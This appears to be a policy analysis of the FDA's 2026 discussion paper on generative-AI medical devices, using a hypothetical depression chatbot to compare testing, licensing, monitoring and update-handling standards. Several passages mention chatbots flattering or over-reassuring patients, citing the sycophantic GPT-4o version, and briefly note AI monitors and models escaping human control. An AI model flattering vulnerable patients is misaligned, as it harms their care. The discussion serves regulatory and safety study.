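The FDA's discussion paper begins with a grid for judging risk. One axis is how independently a function acts. It may give information, direct the user toward an action, act under a clinician's supervision, or act alone. The other axis is how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) recounts some of the FDA's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low. Advising someone with chest pain whether to go to the emergency room ranks high,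 even though the software only gives advice. Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat without a clinician ranks below ordering clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke without one.

The grid applies to each function separately, so the depression chatbot would appear on it more than once. Suggesting a walk carries little risk, while a wrong decision about whether a message calls for a crisis line could be fatal. A conversation can also become more directive as it goes on, and the FDA wants testers to check for this in realistic conversations. A reminder to "talk to your doctor" doesn't make advice less directive. Sending people to the emergency room needlessly counts as an error, as does failing to send people who need to go.

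The grid is a sensible starting point, but Covington notes that the FDA has not yet explained how much evidence each part would require, or how the grid relates to the existing risk classes for devices. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business federation whose members include device makers and model developers, warned in its comment that small differences in how a company describes a device could lead to very different burdens. Companies might then design products around the category boundaries instead of the actual risk. Updates make this worse, because one new line in the system prompt telling the chatbot to give firmer advice could move it into a different category.

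### Testing the finished device

The FDA is considering a two-part assessment before release, with benchmarking followed by what it calls clinical confirmation. Both parts would test the finished device as patients will use it, "and not the foundation model standing alone" (quoted in Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). The app company therefore couldn't rely on the model developer's benchmark scores, because the app's own prompt, filters and retrieval sources also shape the replies.

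Innolitics lists ten elements that the FDA might want companies to benchmark. Three concern safety (recognizing emergencies, staying within the device's purpose and admitting uncertainty). Four concern clinical skill, from medical knowledge to clear communication. Two test whether performance holds up when users phrase things differently or come from different groups, and the last applies only to devices that carry out tasks on their own. The most useful tests for the chatbot would probably be of whether a long conversation can draw it off course or whether it reassures people too readily.

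The FDA wants graders who are independent of both the device maker and the model developer, and it would expect the same of a language model used as a grader. If the app company's chatbot and grader ran on the same developer's model, the company would have to find another grader.

Clinical confirmation could take five forms.

| Form of confirmation | How it works | What it could show about a new version of the depression chatbot |
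|---|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | The device processes real inputs from past patients | Whether it recognizes danger in stored messages |
| Shadow deployment | The device runs alongside live care without affecting it | Whether it would show the crisis line as often as the current version does |
| Standardized patients | Trained actors talk to the device | How it handles a whole conversation |
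| Clinician adjudication | Clinicians judge its outputs in real cases | Whether its replies meet professional standards |
| Prospective study | New patients use the device, sometimes in a randomized trial | Whether patients become less depressed |

Shadow deployment suits updates particularly well because the company can send each live message to both versions and deliver only the old version's reply. It can then compare their decisions without exposing anyone to the new version. Unlike stored messages, actors can respond to whatever the chatbot says. Only a prospective study measures whether the treatment works, though the FDA suggests that some devices might not need one.

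That is not permission to skip trials of therapy chatbots. The agency's advisers called for long, high-quality trials when they discussed such a product in November 2025. According to MedTech Dive, the FDA's device center is also preparing separate guidance on clinical evidence for digital mental health devices.

Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, argues that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are mostly new names for testing that device makers already do. Lenz's more serious criticism is that the paper never discusses how a company should define what a device with varying outputs is supposed to do. A passing score depends on that definition. The app company can easily specify that the chatbot must show a crisis line, but a good reply to "I stayed in bed all day" is much harder to define in advance.

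### Licensing a chatbot like a clinician

The FDA's approach draws on proposals to license medical AI somewhat as states license doctors. According to Innolitics, the agency cites three papers, by Patel and Blumenthal in *JAMA Health Forum*, by Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel in *JAMA*, and by Freyer and colleagues in *Nature Medicine*. Eglovitch reports that the FDA describes two recent studies as concluding that generative AI is "too broad, adaptive, and opaque" for current device rules. The studies propose a system modeled on medical training, with licensing examinations, supervised practice, periodic re-evaluation and public reporting.

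The best argument for a license is that nobody tests a doctor on every patient she might meet. Examiners sample her knowledge and skills, supervisors watch her work, and the public accepts some remaining uncertainty. A chatbot that accepts whatever a patient types also has too many possible inputs to test them all. A common examination could also save money. The FDA asks whether qualified outside organizations could keep secret test sets and run part of the assessment, which would save each company from writing its own and make it harder to train a model on the answers.

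The analogy to medical licensing is weaker for updates. A doctor's knowledge changes gradually after she passes her examination, whereas replacing a chatbot's model is more like putting a different doctor to work under the same license. An annual re-examination could miss several of these replacements, so the product has to be re-examined after each change, with scheduled re-examinations only as a backup for unannounced changes.

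Passing an examination is also weaker evidence of clinical skill in a model than in a person. A person who can answer hard medical questions has usually spent years with patients and can be expected to notice when one is confused. Language models can score well without that ability, and in the Oxford study, people using high-scoring models did not do as well as the models did alone. Licensing the depression chatbot should therefore require testing it in conversations with real or simulated patients as well as on exam questions.

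Supervised practice is the most useful part of the proposal, and it would help after updates too. The app company could have staff watch each new version's conversations with its first few hundred patients, as in the Therabot trial. Staff could then catch a common fault before it reached everyone, though this would not prove that the version treats depression.

The Chamber objects to the word "competency" because it suggests that software has general, human-like ability. The Chamber wants tests of particular tasks, such as gathering information or recognizing when a patient needs urgent care. Most of the FDA's ten elements already resemble such tasks, so the disagreement may be more about what companies can claim after passing the tests than about the tests. The Chamber's wording is better for patients, because "licensed" could easily sound like "as good as a therapist".

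### What happens after a change

The approach in the discussion paper would use the scores from the first assessment as a baseline. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the company would retest the device against the same thresholds on a set schedule and after certain events, such as a change to the underlying model or the way the device runs. This form of comparability testing has the same weakness as always comparing with the original version, since a much-improved device could lose all its gains and still pass.

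The FDA has not decided which changes should need its approval. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes a range of options, from recording a change in the company's own files to getting FDA authorization before making it. An authorized change control plan is one option in between.

The paper treats changes by the foundation model developer as a separate problem. It asks how device makers should detect these changes and judge whether they affect safety or effectiveness. It mentions mechanisms such as contracts and technical controls. A contract could require advance notice and a period when both the old and new models remain available. Technical controls could include replaying the same test messages every night, which Innolitics asked the FDA about in 2024.

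Nightly tests would find a large change sooner than weekly ones, but they wouldn't help the app company reverse it. The question is better put to model developers, who know when they have changed something.

The FDA's main idea for involving model developers is a voluntary master file. A developer would send the agency confidential information about a model, and a device maker could refer to the file with the developer's permission. In an interview with MedTech Dive, Brigid Bondoc of the law firm Morrison Foerster compared this to drug review, in which a maker of gel capsules can show the FDA how it makes them without revealing the process to the drug companies that use them.

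According to Innolitics, the file might cover the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, known failures in health care, test results for different groups of people, and commitments to give notice of updates. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that filing would not authorize the model for any medical use, and that each device maker would still have to show that its own product is safe and effective.

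The commitments on updates would help the app company most. The rest would go to the FDA and might never reach the company, which would still be unable to inspect the model it was renting. The FDA acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose". Medical devices are a small part of their business, and a detailed list of a model's failures could be used against them in a lawsuit. Faster review for devices whose model has a file might persuade device makers to choose such models, giving developers a commercial reason to take part.

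### Accepting more uncertainty before release

The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before release if the company monitors the device more closely afterward. It describes monitoring in which the company repeats its benchmarks, independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, or software checks for shifts in performance.

Innolitics, which sells regulatory services to device makers, proposed to the FDA's advisers in 2024 that monitoring after release take the place of premarket studies. It argues that a premarket study tests one version at one moment, whereas monitoring covers the versions people actually use, and that the cost of premarket studies can bankrupt a company before it sells anything. The first point is right, but monitoring without a comparison group can't show that a treatment works. A company that has never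 run a trial therefore hasn't established a benefit that monitoring could help preserve.

The three kinds of monitoring also find different faults. Suppose the depression chatbot has 100,000 conversations a week, and one in 400 contains a message that signals a risk of suicide. An update raises the share of these messages that the chatbot misses from 4% to 8%, or from about 10 a week to 20. Clinicians who read 500 randomly chosen conversations a week would find a missed message only about once every ten weeks, and by then the update would have caused about 100 extra misses. Replaying 500 stored crisis messages on the day of the update would show about 40 misses instead of 20.

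The clinicians can't save time by reading only the conversations the chatbot flagged, because the messages it missed are in the others. Their review is more useful for finding common faults that nobody thought to test for. If an update made the chatbot flatter patients in 5% of conversations, clinicians who read 500 conversations in the first week would see about 25 examples.

The FDA asks whether other AI systems could do some of this monitoring. They could read every conversation, which would remove the sampling problem. But if the monitor runs on a rented model, an update to that model could be mistaken for a change in the chatbot, or hide a real one.

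Lenz doubts that the FDA will make the exchange. Earlier guidance allowed companies to answer some questions about effectiveness after authorization, but in Lenz's experience the agency has been reluctant to allow this. Lenz also points out that current quality rules call for new testing when a company changes a device's design, while a generative AI device may drift without a design change.

The FDA's TEMPO pilot (Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes) already goes further than the exchange in the discussion paper. The agency announced it in December 2025 alongside a Medicare program that pays for results in chronic conditions, including depression. Participating companies can offer certain digital devices without premarket authorization while they collect data on real patients. One participant is Limbic, whose Limbic Care app tied with a workbook in a 2024 trial. MedTech Dive reports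 that Limbic's product in the pilot delivers cognitive behavioral therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent, so the trial of the text-based app is at best indirect evidence for it.

The FDA has said that it has not evaluated whether the devices in its TEMPO pilot are effective for the uses the pilot covers, so participation is not evidence that a product works. Before-and-after scores won't be enough to show that either, because people on waiting lists also improve. The FDA would learn much more about updates from TEMPO if participants first released each new version to a random half of their patients.

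### The October 2026 comments

RAPS's *GenAI*, an article from a society of regulatory professionals, reports that the discussion paper had received more than 500 comments. Many of the disagreements are about who should do the testing and who should be responsible when a device fails.

Provider groups want technology companies to bear that responsibility, arguing that the makers of these tools are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, 2026). The American Hospital Association filed recommendations on October 19 (AHA News, *AHA details recommendations to FDA on regulatory frameworks for GenAI-enabled medical devices*, 2026). The American Medical Association called for risk-based oversight that protects patients and supports responsible innovation.

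The providers have a strong case on updates, because a clinic that prescribes the depression chatbot can't test a new model before the switch and may not hear about it at all. But "the developer" could mean either the app company or the firm that supplies its model. The app company is already responsible for the finished product under FDA rules. New rules should require the model supplier to give warning of its own changes, because no one else can.

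The Chamber asked that industry and standards bodies help develop the tests. It also opposed treating a device as riskier simply because patients use it directly, since a clinician may still review the output before anyone acts on it. That argument is reasonable for a tool that prepares questions for the next appointment, but not for the depression chatbot, because patients often act on its replies within minutes, with nobody else watching.

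Some device makers care more about having rules at all than about the details. Sharif Vakili, head of UpDoc, praised the paper and told MedTech Dive that without FDA leadership, companies would face a patchwork of regulations or a backlash after somebody behaved badly. Elad Walach of Aidoc, a radiology AI company, called specific guidance helpful but not critical. An older disagreement also remains unresolved. Al-Faruque (2025), in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA’s regulatory approach to generative AI*, reported that the device industry group AdvaMed thought the FDA's existing powers were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted new pathways.

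*How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that patients and their advocates also took part in the consultation. In an interview before the deadline, Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a group for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that AI companions and chatbots need more oversight whether or not companies market them for health. The five standards can protect people who use those products only if the law covers the products. If re-validation is expensive enough, a company could drop its medical claims and sell the same chatbot as a wellness app.

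### Rules for frontier models outside medicine

Companies that develop the most capable models already have rules for re-evaluating them after changes. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required a full assessment when a model was notably more capable than the last one assessed, which it defined as a fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods). It also required a new assessment once six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated.

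OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 relies more on judgment. It covers any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a dangerous level of capability that existing safeguards don't address. Examples include a major new feature on an old model, or a small update that turns out to make a model much more capable. The first version, from December 2023, called for evaluations whenever effective compute doubled.

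The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, from July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to update their report on a model when they have reason to think their case for its safety no longer holds. Reasons could include more training, new tools or extra computing during use. If a company makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before offering the changed model. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions for models that haven't changed or are no riskier than before.

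These triggers are ahead of medical practice in one respect, because they cover new tools, which can matter as much as new weights. But the app company couldn't learn from them whether its patients still recover. They are mainly meant to prevent large-scale harm from a model that, for example, helps with biological weapons or cyberattacks or escapes human control. Most of the people at risk from those harms are not the model's customers, so the market gives developers too little reason to protect them. The rules leave buyers and regulators such as the FDA to decide whether a product is useful.

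Developers also couldn't easily test a foundation model for benefit. Its effect on depression, for example, depends on an app company's prompt, filters and patients. *Safe before sale* (2024) explores how the FDA's approach to governance could apply to foundation models themselves. The safety part of that idea seems workable, but the FDA judges effectiveness against an intended use, and a foundation model has too many uses for that, including coding, poetry and therapy.

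An evaluator worried about biological weapons checks for gains in a model's ability, and tries to get the most out of the model because a determined attacker would do the same. A noninferiority clinical trial checks for losses, and measures what happens when ordinary, tired, distracted people use the model. An update that made the model slightly worse at everything would therefore need little further testing under the frontier rules, but it should worry the app company.

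The sycophantic version of GPT-4o is an example of this gap. It had no obvious new dangerous capability, but it would have been a bad therapist. The EU code lists harmful manipulation among the risks that companies must consider, so an extreme case of sycophancy might count, but a chatbot that had only become less likely to question a patient's gloomy thoughts almost certainly would not.

### Three updates to the depression chatbot

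The five standards differ most clearly when applied to particular updates. In one, the app company adds a sentence to the system prompt telling the model to keep replies short. In another, the model developer tightens its self-harm filter without announcing it. In a third, the developer gives three months' notice that it will retire the model, and the app company has to switch to a successor.

| Standard | Shorter replies | Tighter self-harm filter | New foundation model |
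|---|---|---|---|
| A new trial | None, if the edit counts as minor | None, if the filter isn't part of a major version | A trial with about 2,690 people, for a 5-point margin |
| Comparability testing | Replay conversations; run a trial if the chatbot asks fewer questions or patients make fewer plans | Replay crisis messages once someone notices | Replay everything; differences are almost certain, so a trial follows |
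| A license | Re-examination, if the rules count prompt edits as changes | Re-examination on handling crises | Full re-examination and a new period of supervision |
| Release first, then monitor | Release it and watch usage and PHQ-9 scores | Patients have the new filter before monitoring begins | Switch everyone and watch for harm |
| Pinning | Forbidden, because the prompt is part of the version | Fails, unless the company runs the model and filter itself | Allowed to wait only until the retirement date |

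The prompt edit is the easiest of the three to test in a randomized trial, yet a rule requiring trials for major versions would probably exempt it. The company controls the prompt and can keep the old one for as long as the model lasts, so it can randomly assign new patients to either prompt for months and stop when it has enough data. Comparability testing is the best standard here. The company should replay stored conversations first, then compare the two prompts in a trial if the short replies change how the chatbot works with patients. Relying on monitoring would miss an easy opportunity to randomize, and forbidding the edit would also stop the company from fixing a prompt that was too wordy.

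Even an enormous trial would be a poor way to test the new filter. Suppose 1% of patients mention suicide during treatment, and the filter interrupts their conversations so often that they lose the whole 3-point benefit. The average effect would fall by only 0.03 points, and a trial would need about 630,000 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting that. Re-examination works much better because it tests only the conversations that the filter affects. It should include messages such as "I used to think about dying, but I don't anymore", since a strict filter might cut off patients who are recovering. The company also needs to repeat the examination regularly, because the developer gave no notice of the change. If the new filter fails, the company can't restore the old one, so it should have a second model ready that has already passed.

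No single standard is adequate for the new foundation model. A full trial takes too long, and pinning only postpones the decision. Tests on stored messages can't establish that patients will recover, and monitoring alone would expose every patient to the new model at once. The company could combine these standards within the notice period. It could spend two weeks on replay, a crisis examination and shadow deployment, then three weeks randomly assigning new patients to the old or new model, with extra staff supervising the new one. That would leave eight weeks to follow the last patients enrolled before the old model shuts down.

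If 100 new patients a week took part, each model would have 150. Assuming the models were equally good and scores varied as in the first trial, the company would have about a 58% chance of ruling out a loss of 1.5 points, half of the original effect. It couldn't realistically expect to meet the 0.8-point margin calculated earlier. A regulator could reasonably accept this weaker evidence for a forced update if the new model passed the crisis examination and the company reported the result with its full uncertainty. The regulator should not accept it when the company is switching only to save money and could keep the old model for another six months.
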